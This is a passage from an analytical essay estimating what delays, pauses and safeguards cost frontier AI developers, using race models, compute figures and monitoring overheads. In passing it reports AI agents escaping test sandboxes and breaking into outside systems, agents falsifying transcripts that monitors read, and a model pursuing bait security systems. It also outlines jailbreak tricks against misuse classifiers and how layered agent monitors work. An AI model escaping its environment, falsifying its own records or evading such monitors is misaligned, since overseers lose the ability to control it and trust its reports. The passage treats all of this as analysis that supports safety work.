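Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each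 later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

A winner that had made unsafe choices risked a setback that would erase all its points from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose unsafe in half of the rounds and won therefore had a 30% chance of losing those points.

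The expected payoffs put the groups in different parts of Han's map. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe earn about 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Among players who never change their behaviour, safe play becomes risk-dominant at a maximum risk of about 66%. One would therefore expect the 90% group to play safe much more often than the 60% group.

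The experiment found no such difference. Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had announced the comparison between 60% and 90% in advance, and those averages differed by only 3% of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.03). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. Their other advance prediction, that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices, also failed.

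Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe after their rival had done so. In a model without interactions between the predictors, an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4. For someone who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, that means about 70% of the time. But in the type of analysis they had planned, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the estimate falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. The larger estimate may therefore partly reflect that some pairs were riskier throughout.

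The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about 26% (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the participant's first-round choice, the reduction is 21% and no longer significant. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe again.

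The experiment also cannot separate the effect of delay from that of money, because an unsafe choice was always both faster and better paid. A direct test would give some pairs a safe option that reduces only their points and other pairs one that reduces only their steps, and would start some players with a lead. The experiment does suggest that many people will take large risks to win a race even when they would earn far more if both players were cautious. However, its participants were playing for a few pounds, while a company's board deciding whether to postpone has more time and advice, and more money at stake.

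### Where the argument is weak

The logistic formula assumes that the loser gets nothing. If the runner-up earns $60 billion when the winner earns $100 billion, only the $40 billion difference is at stake, and a month's delay when the rivals are tied costs $5 billion instead of $12.5 billion. The delayed developer also loses that month's revenue, whatever its lead.

How much a runner-up can earn depends partly on whether the winner can exclude others. Gilbert notes that patents give little protection in many industries, so several firms may develop the same technology independently and the first gains mainly a head start. This tends to narrow the gap in earnings between first and second. But if two equal products would drive the price down to cost, the second firm would earn nothing from finishing and might as well stop, leaving the first with the market to itself even without a patent. AI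 developers with nearly identical models may therefore share a market profitably or compete away each other's profits, and the cost of delay will be quite different in the two cases.

A delayed developer may also be able to catch up by copying. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) describes how, when protection is weak, a leading firm's research makes its follower's research more effective through imitation, reverse engineering, licensing and staff who change employers. Suppose copying halves any gap between two developers every six months. The gap left by a one-month delay a year before the end of the race would then shrink to about a week by the finish, and the delay's cost at a tie would fall from $12.5 billion to about $3.1 billion. A delay just before the finish would still cost nearly the full amount because there would be little time left to copy. But copying also keeps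 the race close, so a developer is less likely to build a lead large enough to make later delays cheap.

A fixed cost is no longer the same at any lead if the developer cannot raise more money. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022), a model of firms that must borrow to pay for research, finds that a higher cost of borrowing lowers the probability that anyone makes the innovation. Suppose a developer could buy a month of progress with $5 billion of computing but has already borrowed all it can. If it spends $1 billion on a safeguard, it must give up about six days of progress, which at a tie costs it $2.5 billion in expected winnings. Because the expense now causes a delay, it costs the developer more the closer the rival is. The same safeguard can be a minor expense for a company with plenty of cash, which can pay for it without slowing its research.

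Customers may also reward safety. Cimpeanu and colleagues interpret the chance that an unsafe developer is found out as the chance that customers refuse to adopt its product. This matters a good deal when developers are racing mainly for the revenue they earn along the way. With b at 4 and c at 1, a 50% chance of being found out lowers the risk at which an all-safe race becomes better for both developers from 50% to 33%. When the final prize is much larger than that revenue, losing customers has almost no effect on the result, for the same reason that c has almost none. In Han and colleagues' example, unsafe play still takes over at a 60% risk of a setback, even with a 50% chance of being found out.

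In both models, the punishment only reduces revenue, but customers who stayed away for good would also reduce the prize. If careful testing only earns a developer some extra sales, the profit from those sales has to cover the cost of the delay. With the invented numbers used above, a month of testing would have to bring in $12.5 billion of extra profit if the developer were tied with a rival, but only about $2.8 billion if it had a six-month lead.

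## How to estimate what a month of delay costs

A developer that delays by a month loses capability, money and part of its chance of winning the race. Each loss needs its own estimate, because the units differ and the losses partly overlap. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is a convenient example, since the company has announced a minimum length of six weeks and recently published its finances.

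### Capability lost while rivals keep going

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Testers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, and then fit a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to that length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50% chance. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's evidence that public models are quickly getting better at the kinds of work that AI research requires. To turn time into capability, one has to assume a rate. Suppose that time horizons double every 3.6 months. Over d months, the time horizon of the best models then grows by

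2^(d/3.6) − 1

This comes to 9% in two weeks, 21% in 30 days and 30% in six weeks. If a developer stops when the best models have a time horizon of 20 hours, its rivals will reach about 26 hours six weeks later, leaving the developer 23% below them.

The calculation uses only the growth rate, so it still works if METR has misjudged the length of every task by the same factor. That matters because the human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error in the doubling time puts the six-week figure between 27% and 34%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which is a possible source of bias.

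A 30% longer time horizon also doesn't mean 30% more ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, multiplying task length by the same factor adds roughly the same difficulty. The best models' time horizons are now well above 30 minutes, so a given percentage increase represents a more consistent gain in ability than it did for earlier models.

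The more serious doubt is whether the trend describes ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolation from test scores put the best models' time horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. OpenAI's central internal estimate was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. A constant gap would not affect the calculation, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts. For such work, the loss from a six-week delay would be less than 30%.

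A delay can also be converted into points on a capabilities index. METR plotted Anthropic's models on one such index, with a trend of 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used that trend to convert gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points, between what seemed to be versions of the same model, into three weeks of progress. At this rate, a six-week delay equals about 3.3 points of progress.

All these figures are upper bounds on the loss from a partial pause, because they assume the developer makes no progress during it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the postponement applies to the next model's pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research and development. The company can continue reinforcement learning on its existing models and look for better training methods to use in January. If pretraining normally supplies half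 of a developer's progress, measured in doublings, and the other half continues, the loss from a six-week pause is about 14% instead of 30%. The one-half is a guess, but any estimate for a partial pause should account for the share of progress that continues.

Rivals may slow down too. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much this autumn. If so, Anthropic will have a weaker model in the spring than it would have had without the delay, but it may not have lost ground to OpenAI.

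The upper bound is too low if the developer has to repeat work. In September, OpenAI paused training, testing and some internal use of its newest models after an agent got around the network restrictions of its test environment. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported that OpenAI would begin a new training run with more alignment measures instead of restarting the affected one (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). If the old run had been going for three weeks, OpenAI lost up to three weeks on top of the pause.

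### Idle hardware, interest and late revenue

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives some idea of the money involved. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and compute agreements totalling about $637 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, compares the company's growing business with a figure of $441 billion, so the two articles may be counting different commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that the company has to pay for this computing even though its customers can leave at any time.

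Rojas reports that Anthropic's current models stay on sale during the postponement, so the company loses only what the next model would have added. Revenue of $16.3 billion in half a year is about $90 million a day, or $3.8 billion in six weeks. If we assume that the next model would have raised revenue by 30%, and that half of the extra revenue would have gone on the computing needed to serve customers, a six-week delay costs about $1.1 billion in revenue and $570 million in profit. The loss comes months after the pause, around the time when the model would have gone on sale, and by then the company's sales may be much higher than in early 2026.

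The table below uses invented figures to estimate the cost of idle hardware. The developer owns a training cluster that cost $20 billion and loses its value evenly over five years. The developer borrowed $12 billion of the price at 7% interest. The table excludes electricity because the idle machines are switched off.

| Cost of an idle cluster | 30 days | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | $329 million | $460 million |
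| Interest | $69 million | $97 million |
| Total | $398 million | $557 million |

A developer that rents its cluster pays for both the hardware's loss of value and the interest through the rent, so adding interest to the rent would count the same money twice. Adding loan repayments to the loss of value would also count money twice.

Few developers would leave such a cluster idle for six weeks. Machines meant for pretraining can often run reinforcement learning, safety experiments or the models that customers use. If this other work is worth 80% as much as the postponed work, the loss falls from $557 million to about $111 million.

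The hardware cost and the lost profit also overlap. Anthropic owes its suppliers the same amount whether or not it postpones, so only the lost profit differs between the two schedules. The hardware cost is mainly useful as a stand-in when nobody can forecast that profit. It becomes an additional cost if the developer has to rent extra machines later to catch up, or throws work away. With the invented cluster, discarding three weeks of training would waste about $280 million.

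Interest cancels out in the same way, but a developer still has to pay it on time. A heavily indebted developer that was counting on revenue from its next model could run out of cash during a delay that would have cost it little in the long run.

These sums assume that the length of the delay is fixed in advance. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no end date for its September pause and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An estimate for a pause like this should cover several possible lengths. If two, six and sixteen weeks are equally likely, the average is eight weeks, so an estimate based on the six-week case would be too low. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months and the company expected more, so its budget for the year should allow for several.

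None of this includes any loss in the developer's position in the race. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A lost lead may matter more than the other losses, but it doesn't appear in any company's accounts, so it has to be estimated with a model.

### The value of a month in Gan's model

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much danger competing developers would accept to arrive a month earlier. In the model, three labs race through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each lab puts 50% of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety research, and 45% into serving customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months.

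Gan measures danger as a hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe such as losing control of AI occurs, provided it has not happened already. Adding up the hazard over all the months gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. In Gan's main scenario, the probability at full speed is 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

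Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn, and what they learn makes every later and stronger model less dangerous, but people also spend longer living with each dangerous model along the way. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At full speed, it is 8.3%, which means that if all three labs slowed down enough to arrive a month later, the cumulative hazard would fall by 0.083 and the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

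A single lab has less reason to wait. Its delay removes only a third of that hazard, about 2.75%, because the other two labs carry on. Waiting costs the lab about 2.75% of what it expects to earn: 0.25% because money that arrives a month later is worth slightly less, and 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win the commercial prize. The gain and the loss balance, so the lab continues at full speed.

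Gan expresses this balance as a racing hurdle, the value a month must have before a racing lab accepts the delay:

racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn. With Gan's numbers, the labs act as if a month were worth 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%, in cumulative hazard. Only 0.75 percentage points come from discounting and from each lab counting only its own share of the danger, while the other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

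The 2.75% figure is more useful for estimating a cost in dollars. For a lab that expects to earn $1 trillion if there is no catastrophe, a month's delay costs $27.5 billion. That is about 70 times the cost of leaving the hypothetical cluster idle for 30 days.

Gan's κ plays the same role as k in the logistic formula for two developers. When κ is 0.075 a month, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level, so labs that are behind still have a fair chance. With κ this low, a month's delay reduces a lab's chance of winning by nearly the same amount at a tie as with a six-month lead. Gan's main scenario supports the claim that the contest makes delay costly, but gives little support to the claim that delay costs far more when rivals are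 close.

### How far the result depends on its inputs

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of real labs or real danger. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project scenario |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project scenario |
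| Probability if government caps the risk | 40% | AI Futures Project scenario |
| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project scenario |
| Time in which computing doubles | 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Discount rate | 3% a year | Gan's assumption |
| Prize as a share of everything at stake | 50% | Gan's assumption |
| Research share when labs race | 50% | Imposed by Gan |
| Effect of a month's head start (κ) | 7.5% | Fitted to the research share |

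The last two rows show why the 8.3% is not evidence of how real labs value a month. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on research, then looked for the κ that would make this their best choice. Anything that changes the value of a month at that research share also changes κ. If the probability of a catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the value of a month falls to 1.7%. A month's delay then costs a lab about 0.6% of its expected earnings, or roughly $6 billion for the lab that expects $1 trillion. A one-year head start would need to multiply a lab's odds by only about 1.1 to make the same research share its best choice.

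The fit fails if the probability is below about 11.8%, because no κ can then make 50% the labs' best choice. At 10%, for example, the value of a month is 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% that comes from discounting and shared danger alone. Labs would then put more than half of their computing into research even if speed won them no prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median probabilities of 5 to 10%, though such surveys do not cover a takeoff at full speed, where the danger should be higher.

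The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each extra month spent with a dangerous model adds more hazard. In a nine-month takeoff, this cancels more than half of the benefit of extra safety knowledge. The value of a month peaks when labs put 16% of their computing into research. A lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better to slow almost to a halt or to race as fast as possible. A probability above about 49% under the government cap has the same effect, as does a scenario in which more than about 79% of the danger comes from having dangerous models in use rather than from training stronger ones.

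Gan's model probably understates how much a large running cost would hurt, which matters when comparing running costs with delay. Its labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so they lose nothing by taking computing away from serving them. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs put the remaining 75% into research and serve no customers. The probability of a catastrophe still falls, to 53.6%. A listed company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills could hardly stop serving customers.

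### Exchanging computing for time

The part of Gan's model that gives arrival dates doesn't depend on the prize or on the danger. It needs an assumption about how research speed responds to computing, which Gan calls the research elasticity and sets at one half. Speed then grows with the square root of computing, so a lab needs four times as much computing to do research twice as fast. As a lab's computing doubles every six months, its capacity for research doubles every year. With T as the length of the takeoff in months, Gan's formula becomes

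2^(T/12) = 1 + √(planned research computing / actual research computing) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The last bracket is about 1.83. If a lab halves its research computing, the square root is 1.41 and the right-hand side is 3.59, so T is 22.1 months. Research at any given level of capability and installed computing is 29% slower, but the takeoff takes only 23% longer because the lab's computing keeps growing in the meantime.

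The formula can also convert the extra computing a safeguard uses into a delay. If a safeguard makes all research take 20% more computing, the lab gets as much research as it would normally get from 1/1.2 of its computing. The formula's square root is then √1.2, or about 1.095, and the takeoff lasts about 19.0 months.

| Increase in the computing cost of research | Length of takeoff | Delay |
|---|---|---|
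| 2% | 18.1 months | 3 days |
| 5% | 18.3 months | 8 days |
| 10% | 18.5 months | 16 days |
| 20% | 19.0 months | 1 month |
| 50% | 20.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 100% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |

A large running overhead can therefore set the lab back as much as a moderate delay if the lab cannot get more computing for research. If it can, the lab can keep research on schedule despite a 20% overhead by putting 60% of its planned computing into research instead of 50%. To do that, it has to buy 10% more computing in total or cut the customers' share from 45% to 35%.

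The 20% overhead causes a longer delay when computing is scarce. If the lab's computing stopped growing and the takeoff would still have lasted 18 months without the overhead, the delay would be 1.7 months instead of one. The delay also depends on the elasticity of research speed with respect to computing. If computing keeps growing, the same overhead causes a delay of about 20 days at an elasticity of one quarter and about six weeks at an elasticity of one, where research speed is proportional to computing.

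Researchers disagree about how far computing limits AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of computing, which rules out the strongest claims about such a limit. If labour can replace many experiments, the elasticity may be below one half and running costs may cause less delay than the table shows. But Davidson finds it plausible that computing will become the bottleneck later.

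By the same reasoning, if a lab stops all capability research for six weeks while its stock of computing power keeps growing, the effective delay depends on when it stops. At the start of the takeoff, the delay is about 15 days, because the lab has little computing power then and later makes up the missed work with much more. After 15 months, when the lab is halfway through the model's scale of capability, the delay is about five weeks. Just before the end, it is the full six weeks. A 20% overhead throughout the takeoff delays a lab by more than an early six-week pause does, but by less than a late one.

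### When the price of computing changes

A safeguard that uses a fixed amount of computing costs more when the price of computing rises, and the developer may then change how much safety it buys. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between performance, which helps them beat their rivals, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster.

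When all the competitors are alike and pay the same price, cheaper computing lets them buy more performance and more safety. Whether their systems become safer depends on how quickly the cost of safety rises with performance. Suppose every developer doubles both budgets. Their systems end up safer if the added performance requires only 1.5 times as much safety spending as before, but more dangerous if it requires three times as much. In the second case, a higher price improves safety because developers cut performance by more than they cut safety. Jensen's plain-language account, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, compares this with the idea that slowing AI development may make it safer.

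The results are less consistent when competitors pay different prices. A developer with a very large cost advantage can win while being careful. A small advantage can be worse for safety than none, because a competitor slightly behind may cut safety to catch up. Subsidies for the leader therefore tend to be better than subsidies for those behind, although this depends on the assumptions. Making computing cheaper for the most careful developer can also reduce safety if its rivals respond by taking more risks. Cheaper computing for that developer usually helps when its rivals see almost no danger, perhaps because they were already spending little on safety.

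Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such a discount could offset a safeguard's running cost. For example, if the safeguard raises the computing needed for research by 20%, a discount of about 17% on that computing returns the bill to its original level. But the developer recovers the lost month only if its supplier has the extra computing to deliver.

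## Safeguards paid for in compute and engineering

A supplier can discount the computing a safeguard uses only if someone has measured it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such measurements for monitoring AI agents and filtering dangerous answers, with overheads from about 1% to about 24% of the computing that the model itself uses. Other safeguards mainly take engineers' time.

### Monitoring agents inside the company

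In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider system the company set up afterwards.

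Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to automated reviewers, which use more computing and examine the model's actions, written reasoning and the whole task. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in place by late October: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. Human staff respond to whatever gets through all four.

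OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects worrying activity. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent might therefore keep working for about an hour after detection. According to OpenAI's report on the July incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That judgement was made in hindsight about a known attack, but a day is much longer than the hour a pause might take.

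In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, with large differences between tasks. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by the stronger Astra. A company's total overhead depends on how much of its computing is monitored. If monitored inference makes up half of the computing used for research, monitoring adds 10% to the research total. By the exchange rate derived earlier from Gan's model, that would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by about 16 days if the company could not get more computing.

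The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson attributed the cost to internal research. Leike's point that a steep running cost is easier to bear where there are no customers to lose applies here, although experiments still need the same machines as the monitors. OpenAI has since extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), so the product now also has this kind of running cost.

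A safeguard that adds a constant percentage to the computing used by coding agents can also take up a growing share of a company's total computing. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. Suppose such agents use 1% of a company's computing today, their use doubles every month, and total computing doubles every six months. After six months, the agents use 32% of the total. If monitoring adds 20% to the agents' computing, its share of the total rises from 0.2% to 6.4% over the same period. The trend can't continue for long, because by the eighth month the agents would need all of the company's computing.

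False alarms can add delay to a safeguard's running cost. If ten alarms stop a six-week training run for two hours each while staff investigate, the run loses 20 hours, or about 2% of its length. A developer can avoid most of this delay by paying for more on-call reviewers to shorten the stops.

Some of the evidence that the monitors read may be unreliable. Henry says that METR, which investigated the July incident, found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Detectors that read an agent's internal activity don't depend on what it writes. This is one reason to run them on every token, even though the later reviewers do most of the detailed work.

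### Filters against misuse

Anthropic has greatly reduced the compute needed to run one of its safeguards. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with, generated example conversations from it and trained the classifiers on those. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get around the model's safety training.

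Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing. The improved first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, but added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and caused the model to refuse another 38 of every 10,000 harmless requests.

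Attackers then found ways around it. They split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or got the model to answer in code, for example by referring to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. A classifier that reads the answer together with the question catches more of these tricks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but their first version used about 50% more compute than the old system.

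They reduced the compute needed in two steps. First, they put a classifier about a third as large in front of the big one. The small classifier passed on only about 10% of conversations, but because it ran on all of them, it used about 77% of the remaining compute. They then replaced it with a linear probe, which multiplies numbers the model has already computed by learned weights. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations.

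| System | Computing compared with first version | Approximate share of the model's own computing | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100% | 24% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 36% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 7% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.1 |

The third column is the second multiplied by the first version's 23.7% overhead. The conversion is rough because the systems protected different Claude models, but the last figure is close to the 1% that Anthropic reports for the finished system on Claude Opus 4 traffic. Estimates that give 3.5% as the overhead confuse a figure relative to the first version with an absolute one.

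Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on running its models. The first version would cost it $2.37 billion a year, and the newest about $100 million. If the research behind the improvement cost $50 million, the savings would cover that in about eight days. Not all of the savings came from safety research, however. Even without a first stage, the newer second-stage classifier used only a third as much computing as the old one, partly because of better underlying models and more efficient software.

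The evidence that the system that uses less compute is also more robust is weak. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious weakness. They would have found about four at the first version's rate, so chance could explain much of the difference. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of queries, but the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues set up for their comparison refused only 0.073%. Much of that improvement therefore seems to come from where they set the threshold.

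OpenAI's monitoring also begins with detectors that read internal activity, yet its overhead is about 20 times Anthropic's. A simple formula helps to explain how that can happen:

overhead ≈ cost of first stage + (share passed on × cost of second stage)

Each overhead is a percentage of the computing the model uses. With a probe that uses almost no computing and passes on 5.5% of traffic, a 1% overhead means that the second stage uses about 18% as much computing as the conversations it checks. A 20% overhead could arise if the detectors passed on 5% of an agent's work to reviewers that used four times as much computing as the work itself. Anthropic's filter looks for a narrow range of topics, whereas OpenAI's reviewers look for many kinds of misconduct in long tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. Further research may well reduce the 20% overhead, but data theft can be harder to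 distinguish from ordinary work than a weapons recipe is from chemistry homework.

### Reserving expensive checks for dangerous work

The formula also suggests that a developer might afford much more expensive safeguards by using them on only a small share of tasks. Leike's worry that a running cost drives customers to a cheaper rival is strongest if every task needs the same safeguards, but most tasks could not cause a catastrophe however badly they went. A developer could give those tasks cheap checks and use several independent reviewers, or a slower model that it has examined more thoroughly, for the rest.

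If the special treatment adds 100 times the computing of the task itself, and 0.1% of the work receives it, total computing rises by 10%. If 1% receives it, total computing doubles. The argument holds only if the share is well below 1% or the treatment is more modest. The share has to be measured in computing, not in number of tasks. If the dangerous 0.1% of tasks are long ones that use 2% of the computing, the same treatment triples the total.

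The developer must also be able to tell which tasks are dangerous before they do harm. A task that the first check wrongly classes as ordinary never reaches the second, so if the first check catches 90% of dangerous tasks and the second catches 99% of those, the system catches about 89%. Attackers exploit this weakness when they split a dangerous request into harmless pieces. A developer can make the sorting easier by designing its processes so that dangerous steps happen in only a few places. Companies do this with payments by letting a few employees make them and having everyone else send in a request.

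These conditions are easier to meet for a product than for a frontier laboratory's own research. Drafting emails and fixing websites carry little catastrophic risk, and they may make up much of what customers ask for. Inside the laboratory, agents write training code, handle model weights and run hacking tests. If 20% of that work needs special treatment, even only doubling the cost of that share raises the total cost by 20%. Selective treatment therefore helps least with the work that determines how soon the next model arrives.

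A checker that is expensive to run can be used to train a cheaper one. Anthropic trained its probe on scores that a larger classifier had given to example conversations, so it ran the larger classifier only during training instead of on every answer. Training a faster model on the outputs of a slow, careful agent could likewise turn part of the agent's cost into a fixed cost, provided that the faster model learns the careful behaviour.

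### Alignment training inside existing runs

OpenAI now applies its alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning. The programs that score the model's attempts now detect unsafe behaviour better, and more of the training tasks involve honesty and the harm a model could do to outside systems. The work on Astra also included changes to pretraining and more careful, consistent scoring. Doing more of this work during a training run that would happen anyway removes some of the waiting between the separate steps Leike described.

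The remaining requirements are computing for the scoring, engineers' time and room in the training run. OpenAI gives no percentage for these in its August or September account. Suppose safety tasks add 5% to the work in the six-week reinforcement learning stage of the 28-week plan. With the same machines, the stage takes about two days longer, which delays the release by the same amount because the stage is on the critical path. With 5% more machines, it may take no longer. If the developer instead drops other tasks to make room, the model is ready on time but has had slightly less capability training.

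OpenAI tested the result by giving models the hardest tasks from the benchmark involved in the July incident and leaving the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went after the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The models differ in many other ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the alignment training. But if a large part of the improvement came from that training, two days would be a small sacrifice compared with a pause.

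### What proposed US laws would add

All these figures concern measures that companies adopted voluntarily. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of US safety laws, covering California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mainly require large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results.

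Alexander starts from the budgets of two testing organisations, about $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, and allows $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. That is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a model like GPT-6. Employees of AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1% instead. Alexander adds perhaps another 1% for two likely later demands, outside audits and verifying where chips are. If safeguards took 2%, a US developer that could otherwise train a model 10 times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

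The essay equates a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of one to two years. If equal multiples of computing are worth equal amounts of time, a 2% rise in costs uses up a little under 1% of that lead, or three to six days. This agrees with the conclusion that the laws hardly affect the race with China. US rivals would all face the same requirements, so the laws would change their relative positions even less.

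The weak point of the 1% estimate is its allowance for delay. For a $25 billion training run, 1% is $250 million. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, that would cover about 14 hours of delay for a developer tied with a rival, or about three days for one with a six-month lead. If the required tests delayed a model by two weeks, the estimate would be much too low for a close race, even though the tests themselves cost little. Whether the tests cause a delay depends on when they are scheduled.

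The estimate also leaves out most of what developers now do, including monitoring, misuse filters and rebuilding research environments. It excludes a pause because most people who want one want China to join. If monitoring added 10% to research computing and raised the cost of each model by the same share, the tenfold advantage would fall to about 9.1 and the lead would shrink by 15 to 30 days. Alexander allows that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such burdens. If each added 10% to the original cost, the total cost would double, the advantage would fall to fivefold, and the lead would shrink by roughly four to seven months.

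Alexander replies that allowing advanced chip sales to China would do more damage, cutting the US advantage in computing to about twofold. That is a good reason to worry about chip sales, but it doesn't reduce the safety costs. The essay argues more convincingly that some safety measures also protect the lead, since securing a data centre so that an AI can't escape makes it harder for foreign spies to get in. A developer that fears theft would want to pay for part of that work anyway.

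### When engineering work starts late

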